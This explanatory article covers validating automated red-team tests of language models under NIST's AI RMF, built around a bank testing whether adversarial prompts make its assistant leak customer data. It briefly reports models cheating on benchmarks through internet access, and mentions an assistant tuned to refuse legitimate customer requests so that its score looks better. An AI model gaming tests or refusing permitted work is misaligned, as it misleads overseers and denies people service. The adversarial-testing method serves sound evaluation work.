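# Validating automated tests of language models under the Measure 1 category of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

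## What the NIST framework asks for and what "validated" means

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a guide to handling the risks of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce, released version 1.0 in January 2023. Its MEASURE 1 category covers how to choose methods for measuring those risks. For systems that run on language models, the method is often an automated test, in which software called the testing tool sends prompts to the model, grades the responses without a person reading them, and reports a score.

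Organisations use scores from automated tests to decide whether a product is safe enough to release, but NIST does not certify testing tools or set a minimum standard for the evidence behind a score. Organisations that run tests therefore have to work out what would make a result a validated measurement, and auditors have to work out what evidence to ask for.

A hypothetical bank wants to know whether outsiders can trick its customer service assistant into revealing other customers' data. Its testing tool sends 400 adversarial prompts, five times each, and the tool's automated grader flags 120 of the 2,000 responses as leaks. The attack success rate (the share of adversarial attempts that the grader counts as producing the unwanted behaviour) is therefore 6%. The bank's limit is 5%, or 100 flagged responses, so the assistant fails by 20 responses.

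### MEASURE 1 and its three subcategories

NIST sorts risk management into four functions. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, describes Govern as covering top-level policy and organisational culture, Map as putting a system's risks and benefits in context, Measure as assessing and quantifying risks, and Manage as the steps that follow. NIST designed Govern to run through the other three. Staff at the bank would be mapping when they note that the assistant can read account records and that any stranger can type to it. They would be measuring when they run the 400 prompts, and managing when they decide whether to launch.

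MEASURE 1 is a single sentence: "Appropriate methods and metrics are identified and applied." It has three subcategories, and NIST suggests actions for each in *Measure*, a chapter of the framework's online companion, the Playbook.

Under MEASURE 1.1, an organisation chooses approaches and metrics for measuring the risks it found while mapping, starts with the most significant, and documents any risk that it will not or cannot measure. In the Playbook, NIST asks for written criteria for the choice of metric, including the metrics the organisation considered and dropped, and a written justification of each decision not to measure. The bank would explain in its file why it counts responses that leak data rather than, for example, customers whose data leaked. It would also record that the 400 prompts leave out indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that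 the assistant later reads.

The Playbook also suggests, under Measure 1.1, that organisations find tests to show whether a system is "fit for purpose and functioning as claimed". Engineers call checking the first validation and checking the second verification. NIST applies both checks to the AI system here, but a tester also has to apply them to the test itself.

MEASURE 1.2 comes closer to that. Under it, organisations should regularly reassess the metrics themselves, because operating conditions, data and models all drift. It also includes the most demanding action in the category, "Assess external validity of all measurements". NIST explains external validity as the degree to which measurements from one context generalise to others. Suppose the bank's security staff wrote all 400 prompts in English, each as a single message. A fraudster may write in Polish, or build up a story over twenty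 messages, and somebody has to find out whether the 6% figure still applies in those cases.

MEASURE 1.3 calls for regular assessments by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or" by independent assessors, so a colleague from another department can satisfy it. The Playbook actions are somewhat stricter. NIST suggests using separate testing teams, checking whether testers have enough independence, standing and resources, and considering whether the process gives anybody an incentive to find risks. In the same passage, NIST notes that measures that go beyond averages over test cases and look for pockets of serious failures can make risk management more reliable. For example, an average attack success rate of 6% could conceal one type of attack that works nearly every time.

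NIST names things to examine but doesn't specify how to examine them or what result would be good enough. A bank could therefore follow nearly all of this sensible guidance and still have a grader that mistakes masked card numbers for leaks.

### The MS-1 actions in NIST AI 600-1

NIST followed with a more detailed text in July 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1). It contains numbered actions for organisations that build or use generative AI, and those for MEASURE 1 have the prefix MS-1. It does not define a validated method.

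MEASURE 1.1 has nine actions and MEASURE 1.3 has three. MEASURE 1.2, the subcategory on whether metrics are appropriate, has none. Five of the nine actions under 1.1 deal at least partly with content provenance (tracing where a text or image came from). The other four cover metrics for public feedback exercises, monitoring for unequal treatment of different groups, deciding where red-teaming (structured attempts to find flaws) would help most, and recording risks that cannot be measured quantitatively. The word "valid" occurs once, in MS-1.1-005, where it describes the outputs a model should keep producing while people try out new ways of measuring it. The three actions under 1.3 concern whom to consult and who runs the exercises. MS-1.3-003, for instance, is a check that the people who run structured feedback exercises do not also develop the model.

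The gap exists partly because the public working group behind the document limited itself to governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. NIST noted that it might add the missing subcategories later.

Three passages outside MS-1 come closer. MS-2.3-002 reads, in full, "Evaluate claims of model capabilities using empirically validated methods." It doesn't specify what the validation consists of or who should have done it. MAP 2.3 ends a list of matters to identify and document with "construct validation" (a construct is the property that a test is meant to measure, such as the tendency to reveal private data when tricked). The five actions beneath it concern comparison with known facts, the suitability of data, fact-checking, the detection of synthetic content and adversarial testing, and none of them addresses constructs.

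MS-2.13-001 is the best of the three actions, and a good choice for an auditor who wants to hold the bank to only one. It asks organisations to build measurement error models for their pre-deployment metrics to show that each metric has construct validity, which NIST explains with the question "does the metric effectively operationalize the desired concept". Organisations should also estimate and document the biases and statistical variance of their metrics. The action does not include a procedure for building an error model or specify how much error would disqualify a metric.

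NIST explains in Appendix A of the same document why it could not be more exact. The available pre-deployment tests may be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to the setting in which people will use the system. Giving a model a professional licensing exam does not guarantee that it is valid or reliable in that profession. Jailbreaking tests, which try to get a model to ignore its restrictions, "may not systematically assess validity or reliability risks", and the bank's 400 prompts are a jailbreaking test. Results from laboratory conditions and benchmark datasets may not extrapolate to real use, and NIST expected the gap to widen because models react to small changes in the wording of a prompt and people use them in very many different contexts.

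The AI RMF lists the "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" among the challenges of measuring AI risk. NIST adds that a metric developed by an institution may reflect that institution's circumstances more than the harm being measured. NIST has since given more specific guidance in NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests, and NIST AI 800-3, on the statistics of those tests.

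### The standing of these texts

Both the AI RMF and the generative AI profile are voluntary, although laws and audit standards can refer to them. According to a notice at the top of the Playbook, NIST is updating AI RMF 1.0 and will update the Playbook afterwards. NIST had not published a revised framework by early December 2026. An organisation that cites MEASURE 1 in its files should therefore record the version and the date.

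NIST's current web pages also use "SI" where they used to use "AI", because federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump signed an executive order to replace the older term on 29 September 2026.

There is no list of approved tools. MS-2.3-004 mentions Dioptra, NIST's own test environment, but only as an example. The closest thing to a list is the Metrology Center, an online catalogue in which NIST matches metrics, methods and tools to the characteristics of trustworthy AI and the stages of a system's life. Anyone can propose an entry by filling in a file that describes one metric or method, which takes about half an hour. The review is public. NIST states that inclusion "does not constitute NIST endorsement, validation, or determination of suitability", so a vendor can't use a listing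 as evidence that NIST has validated its tool.

The catalogue is still useful, at least for showing that metrics with the same name can measure different things. It has two entries called "Attack Success Rate". For privacy, the term means the fraction of test instances in which an adversary uses a model or dataset to correctly link a subject to their identity or sensitive attributes. For security, it means the percentage of adversarial inputs that a system misclassifies, which suits a classifier better than a chatbot. The bank's 6% is a third quantity, the share of responses that a grader flagged, so the bank cannot use evidence about the other two to support it.

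### Validation, validity and their neighbours

The AI RMF takes its definition of validation from ISO 9000, which defines the terms used in the international quality management standards. Validation is "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence", that something meets the requirements for a specific intended use or application. Verification is the narrower task of showing that something works as specified.

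The bank can verify its tool in an afternoon. Staff check that the tool sends each of the 400 prompts five times and logs 2,000 responses, that the grader applies its rule as written, and that 120 divided by 2,000 is 6%. The tool could pass all of these checks even if no fraudster would try its prompts. To validate the tool, the bank first needs to state what it will use the score for, such as deciding whether the assistant may go live for retail customers, and then gather evidence that the score is good enough for that use.

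The related term "validity" comes from educational and psychological testing, where the profession's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) define it as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Validity therefore applies to an interpretation of a score. The bank's 6% might well support the claim that this month's assistant leaks more than last month's under the same prompts, but it would be very poor support for the claim that 6% of real attacks will succeed. Calling a tool "validated" is therefore incomplete without saying what it is validated for.

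"Reliability" has two meanings, which reports on AI mix up. In the AI RMF, it is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. The reliability of a score is its consistency across repeated measurements. Metrologists distinguish two kinds of consistency. Repeatability is agreement between results that the same team gets with the same tool and settings, while reproducibility is agreement between results from different teams, tools or settings that measure the same thing. If the bank's staff run the test on Monday and Tuesday and get 6.0% and 5.8%, that is evidence of repeatability. If an outside firm writes its own prompts for the same risk and gets 14%, it has found a reproducibility problem or perhaps measured something else.

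A reliable score can still be wrong. A grader that counts every masked card number as a leak will repeat that error every time it runs.

Finally, uncertainty describes the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measured quantity, given what one knows. If the plausible values for the bank's leak rate run from 4% to 8%, the test has not established whether the assistant is over the 5% limit.

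### What laboratories mean by a validated method

These definitions leave open how much a tester has to show, and when. Laboratories that measure things like lead in drinking water or the strength of steel have long had a working answer in ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. It applies one rule to standard methods and another to all other methods.

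A laboratory that adopts a standard method, published by a recognised body and used within its intended scope, only has to verify it, because others have already validated it. Before starting work, the laboratory must show that its staff and equipment can achieve the performance the method requires, and keep the records. A laboratory that develops its own method, modifies a standard one, or uses a standard one outside its scope must do the validation itself, as extensively as the application requires. It must then record the procedure it followed, the requirements, the performance it found, the results, and a statement that the method is fit for the intended use.

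Under this rule, nearly every automated test of a language model needs validation. There is no agreed standard method for testing whether an assistant leaks customer data, as NIST's remark about the lack of consensus implies, so the bank's 400 prompts are a laboratory-developed method. Even a well-known public benchmark would need validation once the bank translated the prompts, put its own instructions in front of the model or swapped the grader for a cheaper one, because each of these changes modifies the method. MEASURE 1 does not require the bank to follow ISO/IEC 17025, which was not written with language models in mind. But the AI RMF takes its definition of validation from ISO, and ISO/IEC 17025 is the most developed account of how to put that definition into practice.

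A laboratory validates a method by determining its performance characteristics. Most of them carry over.

| Characteristic | What a chemist checks | What a tester of language models would check |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The average gap between the results and a reference value | The gap between the tool's leak rate and the rate that careful human readers find in the same responses |
| Selectivity | Whether other substances in the sample set off the instrument | Whether the grader also flags things that resemble a leak, such as an account number the model made up |
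| Detection limit | The smallest amount that the method can tell from a blank sample | The smallest leak rate that the test can tell from zero |
| Robustness | The effect of small deliberate changes in the procedure | The effect of rewording prompts, changing their order or updating the grader |
| Precision | The scatter of repeated results | The scatter of the score over repeated runs, and between teams |

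Testers of language models are most likely to forget the detection limit, because a clean result looks like good news. If the true leak rate is *p* and the grader never errs, the chance that it flags nothing in 400 independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^400. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.75%, so a clean result is still compatible with a leak in roughly one attack out of 133. With 2,000 independent attempts, the figure would be 0.15%. The bank sends 400 prompts five times each, and a prompt that fails once is likely to fail again, so its 2,000 attempts are not independent and the limit lies somewhere between 0.15% and 0.75%.

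A real grader makes mistakes, which raises the limit further. Chemists handle the same problem by running a blank, a sample known to contain none of the substance. The bank can do the same by connecting the assistant to an empty customer database and sending all 400 prompts. Any flag is then a false alarm. If the grader flags 1% of responses from an assistant that has nothing to leak, a score of 1% on the real system is no evidence of a leak.

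The comparison with chemistry is imperfect in two ways. First, a chemist can buy a reference material, such as water with a certified lead content, but nobody sells a chatbot with a certified leak rate, so the tester has to make a substitute, for example by planting fake customer records and a known weakness. Second, and more fundamentally, a water sample has a definite lead content before anybody measures it, while a chatbot's "leak rate under attack" has no value until somebody specifies which attacks are used, who carries them out and how patient the attackers are. Metrology covers how well a method measures a quantity as defined. Whether the definition matches what the bank is worried about is a question of validity in the psychologists' sense, so a tester needs both traditions.

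### The parts of a testing tool and their errors

A single percentage comes out of a testing tool, but at least five components go into it, and an error can enter at each.

**Test items.** An item is one prompt or task together with its grading rule. The most common weakness is poor coverage. The bank's 400 prompts might be 40 ideas in ten wordings each, in which case they carry much less information than 400 distinct ideas would, and whole families of attack may be missing. Evaluators can compare their items against published taxonomies, such as the draft that NIST (2026) released on 9 November, which sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. Individual items can also be faulty. NIST warns that commonly used test datasets contain labelling errors, and asks organisations to document any overlap between test data and training data, since a model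 may have learnt to refuse only the published wording of an attack.

The target of the test is the system customers will use, which is a language model plus the bank's instructions, filters, connection to account records and anything else the developers have added. A tool that tests the bare model, or a copy without the filters, measures a different system. Without the filters, the score will probably be too high. If the test copy has no access to customer data, the score will be near zero whether or not the system is safe. The supplier may also replace the underlying model between the test and the launch.

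**Settings** include the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, the maximum response length, the number of turns in a conversation and the tools the model may call. A limit of 100 words can cut a response off just before the account number. The test sends each prompt five times because responses vary randomly. The number of repeats is also a choice, and an attacker can try fifty times.

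**The automated grader** may be a fixed rule, such as a search for strings that look like account numbers, or a second language model with written instructions (an "LLM judge"). Either kind raises false alarms and misses leaks. With a margin of 20 responses, a modest error can reverse the verdict. If 30 of the 120 flags are false alarms and the grader missed nothing, the true count is 90 and the rate is 4.5%, within the limit. If all 120 flags are right but the grader missed 30 leaks, the rate is 7.5%. A fixed rule will tend to miss leaks described in words, such as "she lives above the bakery on Mill Street", while a second language model may catch that one but judge the next similar case differently.

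**Aggregation** turns the 2,000 labels into one number. If 200 of the 2,000 calls timed out and the tool counted them as safe, it would report 6% when the rate over the 1,800 actual responses was 6.7%. The pattern of the flags matters even more. If the 120 flags come from 24 prompts that worked all five times, then 6% of the attacks work. If they come from 120 different prompts that each worked once, then 30% of the attacks work at least once in five tries. The tool reports 6% in both cases, but the bank's engineers would repair the two systems quite differently, and a persistent attacker would have five times as many usable prompts against the second.

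## Stating the claim and choosing the test

Before running its test, the bank should write down the claim the test is meant to support. Staff who have already seen a score of 6% will be tempted to word the claim to fit it.

A weak version of the claim would be "the assistant is 94% safe". The figure means only that the grader flagged 6% of the test responses and left the other 94% unflagged. Readers may take it to mean that 94% of customers are safe, or that any attack by anyone fails 94% of the time. Even if the second reading were right, "safe" would be an odd word, because a fraudster who sent 100 such messages in an evening could expect about six leaks. This version is also impossible to refute, because it leaves out which assistant it is about, what counts as safe and who is attacking.

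A defensible version, invented like the rest of the example, is longer:

> When an outsider with no inside knowledge sends version 2.3 of the assistant a single English message meant to extract another customer's data, the assistant reveals true personal data about another customer in no more than 5% of attempts. This applies to the launch configuration, with the bank's filters and account connection switched on. The bank will use the result to decide whether to open the assistant to retail customers.

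It has six parts, and leaving any of them out causes a particular kind of trouble.

| Part | The bank's wording | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Version 2.3 in its launch configuration | The supplier replaces the model and the old score stays in the file |
| Construct | Revealing true personal data about another customer | Staff argue afterwards about whether an invented account number counts |
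| Population | Outsiders with no inside knowledge who are trying to extract data | Somebody applies the score to dishonest employees |
| Conditions | A single message in English | Somebody applies the score to a conversation of twenty messages |
| Decision | Whether to open the assistant to retail customers | Another team reuses the score to launch a product for businesses |
| Limit | No more than 5% of attempts | Managers choose a limit after seeing the result |

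The limit also needs a unit, because the share of attempts that work can differ widely from the share of prompts that ever work. The bank should state whether only its best estimate or the whole range of plausible values must be below 5%.

This claim is much narrower than "94% safe", and the bank's result counts against it. But people can check it and see which parts of the bank's problem it leaves out.

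### Why testers validate a use of a score

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* treats validity as a property of an interpretation of a score, so the bank cannot buy a testing tool that is already valid. Samuel Messick, a theorist of testing whose work shaped that view, also applied validity to the actions that people base on a score.

Michael Kane, another theorist of educational testing, turned this into a working method. The tester writes out each inference between the raw responses and the decision, then looks for evidence on each, especially the doubtful ones. The bank has four inferences to defend:

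1. Scoring: the 120 flagged responses really are leaks, and the others are not.
2. Generalisation: the rate for these 400 prompts would hold for other prompts of the same kind.
3. Extrapolation: the rate for such prompts is close to what real fraudsters would achieve.
4. Decision: a rate above 5% is a good reason not to launch.

A better grader helps only with the evidence about scoring. A testing tool's vendor could supply that evidence and perhaps some about generalisation, but it cannot give the bank a complete validation because it does not know who will attack the bank or what a leak would cost.

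Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this way of thinking to AI in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), they showed that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated targets. In one of their cases, the developers of a healthcare algorithm used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their need for care. NIST similarly complains that claims about abilities such as mathematical reasoning often don't match what the benchmark measures.

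*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) starts from the claim and asks what evidence it needs. A high score on a mathematics benchmark is fairly direct evidence that a model can solve the sort of problem found in mathematics tests, but much weaker evidence that it can reason in general. Likewise, the bank needs little more than a sound grader to claim that the assistant leaked in response to these prompts, but it needs much more evidence to claim that the assistant protects customers' privacy.

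In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) describe a fuller procedure with four levels, adapted from a framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The background concept is everything that people at the bank might mean by "leaking customer data". The bank narrows this to a systematised concept, an explicit definition tied to things people can observe. It then builds measurement instruments, which here are the prompts, the grader's instructions and the rule for adding up the labels. The instruments produce measurements, such as the 6%.

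The definition of a leak needs careful thought because reasonable people will disagree about some cases, such as the assistant giving the last four digits of somebody's card or confirming that a named person is a customer. The bank's data protection officer and complaints staff should have a say, but they are unlikely to read the grader's code. Wallach and colleagues recommend debating the concept separately from the instruments, partly so that people like these can join in. If nobody writes the definition down, the engineer who writes the grader's instructions will settle such questions alone, perhaps without noticing.

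An earlier paper, *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024), treats validity problems as slippage between the four levels. In its example, crowdworkers label outputs as stereotyping or not, although nobody has defined stereotyping. Even a well-motivated construct does not automatically produce a working instrument, a point for which *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) cites Messick.

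Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about validity. In the bank's case they might look like this:

- Face validity: a fraud investigator reads the prompts and the definition of a leak and finds them reasonable.
- Content validity: the prompts cover every important way of asking for somebody else's data.
- Convergent validity: the assistants that leak most under the test are also the ones that leak most to skilled human attackers.
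- Discriminant validity: the score does not simply follow something else, such as the length of the responses.
- Predictive validity: the score forecasts how often the assistant leaks after launch.
- Hypothesis validity: the score behaves as theory predicts, so that it rises when staff switch off the filters.
- Consequential validity: using the score has acceptable effects, and engineers don't lower it by making the assistant refuse customers who ask about their own accounts.

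Of these, face validity takes the least effort to assess but is the most subjective, so Wallach and colleagues want other evidence alongside it. Assessing convergent and discriminant validity requires comparing several tests, which is hard for one bank but feasible for researchers. For example, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) assesses both across 56 benchmarks.

All of this evidence applies only to the context in which it was collected. Wallach and colleagues say that testers have to examine validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context. If the bank starts using the same 400 prompts to test an assistant for its mortgage advisers, who are allowed to see other people's data, the old evidence does not apply to that assistant.

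### The case for fixed, shared tests

A serious objection to so much tailoring is that if every organisation writes its own claim and test, nobody can compare the results, and an organisation that wants a good score can write an easy test. A fixed public test removes that freedom. It is also cheap, and other users have probably already found some of its faults.

Small differences in procedure can change scores. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a lengthy investigation in which people traced inconsistent scores to different evaluation harnesses (the software that runs a test). In the same article, IBM Research defends benchmarks, despite their flaws, as the best tools industry has for tracking progress.

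*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attack success rates, argues that applying the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. Suppose the bank sends one public set of attacks to two assistants. The first can look up accounts and leaks in 6% of attempts, while the second has no access to accounts and never leaks. Although the procedure was identical, the results are useless for comparing the assistants' safeguards, because the second had no account data to leak. A Polish bank and a British bank, on the other hand, could use entirely different prompts and still compare their rates fairly, provided that they defined a leak in the same way, sampled the same kinds of attack and checked their graders equally well.

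Fixed tests work best when only one thing changes. The bank should send the same prompts to this month's version and last month's to find out whether the new one leaks more. A public benchmark is also a sensible way to cut twenty candidate models down to three. But the launch decision depends on the assistant's leak rate, and the assistant that ranks first on a public benchmark could still be over the bank's limit.

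So the bank can hold some parts of its test fixed and tailor others. *Best Practice* is a guide to automated evaluation from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It says evaluators should always judge outputs by the same criteria, rubrics and graders, but how strictly they standardise the prompts and settings that produce those outputs depends on what they want to learn.

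I would not dismiss the worry that the test will be too easy, since the people who write the bank's test may well want the product to launch. Preregistration helps. The International Network describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving the planned experiments, and even a draft of the report, before work on the model begins. Someone outside the product team can then object to weak prompts while they are still easy to change.

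### What 445 published benchmarks look like

An organisation that uses an existing benchmark also adopts its builders' decisions about what to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examined how well benchmark builders had made such decisions.

The review began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Before the screening, the model was tested against human labels on 50 articles and scored 84% on F1, a measure that combines missed and wrongly included cases. Then 29 expert reviewers read the 522 articles and kept 445. For each one, they recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its builders claimed.

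Almost all of the articles had a weakness in at least one of those areas. About 78% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers give "harmlessness" as a typical case. About 61% of the definitions covered several abilities combined. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

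Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity. The reviewers counted fairly modest evidence, including authors' suggestions that their design better captured users' intentions.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles, and their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The articles also stop at 2024, and just 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, the topic closest to the bank's. The general finding is still hard to dismiss, because these articles had passed peer review at the field's main conferences, and a vendor's private prompt set has usually had less scrutiny.

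Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist: define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, build a representative dataset, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's construct validity.

Bean and colleagues' second recommendation is to test separately for abilities that a task can require but the test isn't meant to measure, such as following complicated instructions. This is easy to overlook in a safety test. An assistant that can't follow an elaborate attack won't leak data, and the bank would count that failure as safety. A simple control is to have a logged-in customer ask for their own data in equally elaborate language. If the assistant can't handle that request, the absence of leaks under attack is little evidence that it is safe.

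### Drafts that turn the theory into procedure

NIST and its partners published three guides in 2026 that describe much of this process as a series of steps, but none of them fits the bank's test exactly.

The most detailed guide is NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now also listed on NIST's site as CAISSI), the part of NIST that writes guidance on evaluating AI models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST had not listed a final version among its updates by early December, so anyone citing the guide should call it a draft. The newest draft in that list, SP 2400-801, covers evaluating "SI-driven uplift" and is open for comment until 22 February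 2027.

The three main parts of NIST AI 800-2 cover defining the objective and selecting benchmarks; designing, running and debugging the test; and analysing and reporting the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarises the first part as saying that evaluators should specify the construct and the intended use of the measurements, and document whether each benchmark measures the construct directly or is only a proxy for it. CAISI also wants evaluators to qualify their claims when reporting results, and not to apply a result beyond its intended scope. The claim "The assistant is 94% safe" would not meet these recommendations, because it specifies neither the construct nor the intended use and has no qualifications.

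CAISI wrote the draft mainly for tests of capability, meaning what a model can do, but notes that many of the practices also suit other properties. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks CAISI to widen that scope by making reliability, which it takes to include the severity of a system's failures, an objective in its own right. It also cites CAISI's point that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour, which is relevant to the bank. The bank's claim concerns an average, and its managers would probably learn more from a second claim about the most successful kind of attack.

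The International Network published its guide in July 2026 for third-party evaluators who use existing tests, and based it partly on NIST AI 800-2. Under the guide, an evaluator first establishes the purpose of the evaluation, then defines the construct, then considers whether the test measures it. Several instructions match the checklists of Bean and colleagues almost word for word, including the one to provide a "precise and operational definition". Evaluators should also record what each candidate benchmark is claimed to measure and how accurate that claim is, and read the test items where they can.

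The guide warns that deciding to automate grading creates pressure to choose constructs that a machine can score easily. At the bank, searching for strings of digits is much easier than recognising that a response has described somebody's divorce, so the test may gradually become a test for leaked digits. The International Network therefore treats the choice to automate grading as a separate design step that needs its own justification.

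However, the International Network's guide excludes red-team testing, even when it is automated. It also excludes evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the building of new tests. The bank has built its own automated red-team test of how its assistant behaves, so all three exclusions apply. The bank can still follow the guide's steps on objectives and constructs, which don't depend on the type of test, but it can't cite the guide to justify the whole exercise.

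NIST's third text, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is broader. It introduces a draft, NIST AI 200-2, on how to build a custom assessment of any AI system. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST announced the draft on 7 August and took comments until 6 October. The assessment consists of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks, and the Blocks relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The bank might treat the run of 400 prompts as one Event and a week of attacks by hired testers as another, both producing data on a Block about leaks.

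*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the four stages. An organisation states and organises its objectives, defines and builds the assessment, applies it and takes measurements, then combines and questions the results. Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, notes that the draft uses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. If the bank's engineers earn a bonus for getting below 5%, they will find ways to do it, and some of those ways will not improve privacy.

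TEVV-Athlon suits the bank's purpose best, because it starts from the organisation's own decision and isn't limited to capability. NIST AI 800-2 gives much more help with the details of an automated test. A bank could reasonably use TEVV-Athlon to plan the assessment and NIST AI 800-2 to run the automated part. It has little reason to wait for something stricter, because when NIST outlined a proposed international standard on TEVV, it did not expect to include prescriptive recommendations on methods, which were changing too fast.

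### Choosing the items

Once the bank has written the claim, it can judge whether its 400 prompts are the right ones. The prompts are a sample of all the messages the claim covers, and the score depends on the mix of prompts as much as on the assistant.

Suppose the prompts fall into three families. The grader flags 1% of the responses to 200 direct requests for another customer's data, 4% of the responses to 100 prompts from somebody posing as a joint account holder, and 18% of the responses to 100 prompts from somebody posing as bank staff. That makes 10, 20 and 90 flags, or 120 in 2,000 responses, which gives the reported 6%. If 60% of real attempts were direct requests, 30% came from false account holders and 10% from false staff, the weighted rate would be 3.6%, well within the limit. If the shares were 20%, 40% and 40%, it would be 9%. The reported 6% weights each family only by how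 many prompts somebody chose to write for it.

The remedy is stratified sampling, which means listing the families, deciding how much weight each should have, and then sampling within each one. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling even in part, and 12.3% took their items only from convenient datasets. The weights have to come from evidence about real use, such as the bank's fraud records. If the bank has no such evidence, it should report the three rates separately.

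The International Network tells evaluators to avoid tests that are too easy or too hard, and to watch for saturation, which occurs when scores on a benchmark no longer distinguish between good models. In a security test, difficulty means the strength of the attack, so if every current assistant resists all 400 prompts, the bank learns only that its prompts are out of date.

But the advice about difficulty is meant for comparing models, and it can distort an estimate of a rate. Dropping the 200 prompts that worked least often would make the test better at telling two assistants apart. If none of those prompts had ever worked, dropping them would also double the measured leak rate to 12%, with no change in the assistant. Adding prompts can lower the rate in the same way. If somebody adds 100 prompts that never succeed, the tool will report 120 flags in 2,500 responses, or 4.8%, and the assistant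 will pass. An auditor should therefore ask who added or removed items, and when.

Some items will be faulty. If 100 of the prompts ask about customers who don't exist in the test database, the assistant can't leak anything in reply, and the rate over the other 1,500 responses is 8%. The answer key can also be wrong. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, that made agents look overconfident on tasks they had solved. When they used only a verified subset of the tasks, the agents' scores for predicting their own success improved in almost every case. The bank has only 400 prompts, so two people could read every one in a couple of days.

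More items reduce the effect of chance, and the International Network recommends a power analysis, which calculates how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. The items also need to be diverse, because adding more of the same kind does not stop a shared quirk from affecting the whole score. If a language model wrote all 400 prompts, they may share a polite and grammatical style that few fraudsters have. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 47.5% of the benchmarks used synthetic examples to increase their size. Bean and colleagues note that a smaller, well-designed set can have higher construct validity than a larger one, and costs less to run.

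### Contamination and blind test sets

Contamination means that a model's training data includes content from the test. It raises the score on a knowledge test because the model has seen the answers. In the bank's test, it would lower the leak rate, because the model may have learnt to refuse those particular prompts.

Contamination can also come from sources other than training data. Smith reports that CAISI regards whether to allow internet access during a test as a particularly consequential choice, because a model can look up the answers. CAISI has seen this happen. When NIST searched its past records for cheating, the successful cases on coding and security benchmarks included models that had used the internet. The bank's staff can also contaminate the test by adjusting the filters until the 400 prompts stop working and then reporting the score on the same prompts.

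The bank can check whether the model has learnt published attacks by writing new prompts of the same kinds and comparing the results. If the grader flags 1% of responses to the published attacks and 8% of responses to new ones of similar difficulty, the model has probably learnt the published ones. As a precaution, an outside firm could hold a set of prompts that neither the bank's engineers nor the model's supplier sees in advance. The prompts pass through the supplier's servers each time the firm runs them, however, so the bank needs either a contract that bars the supplier from training on them or a supply of new prompts.

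NIST has begun to offer blind testing itself. Its plan for the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), dated 24 July 2026, describes a sequestered test environment (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, and NIST publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. Because every model is tested on the same hidden data with the same metrics, the design keeps the main advantage of a shared test and removes much of the risk of contamination.

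AITE will not help the bank for some time. It started with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page lists the subjects as image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. Keeping test items secret also does not improve external validity. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* cautions against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Outsiders will find it harder to notice badly chosen prompts if the prompts are secret, so an independent reviewer should see them even if the public can't.

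### The record of unmeasured risks

Every choice so far has left something out, and each gap belongs in the record described in MEASURE 1.1. Marks suggests that compliance staff ask "What didn't we test?" before relying on a result. They can find much of the answer by going through the claim part by part. "Outsiders" excludes employees, "a single message" excludes long conversations, and "English" excludes people who write in other languages.

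The construct leaves out more than any of these, because a leak test covers only leaks. The Princeton researchers had a language model check full transcripts from τ-bench against a list of rules, and the most common violation across all the models was an incorrect charge or refund. A bank that tested only for leaks could launch an assistant that protects everyone's data but regularly refunds the wrong amount.

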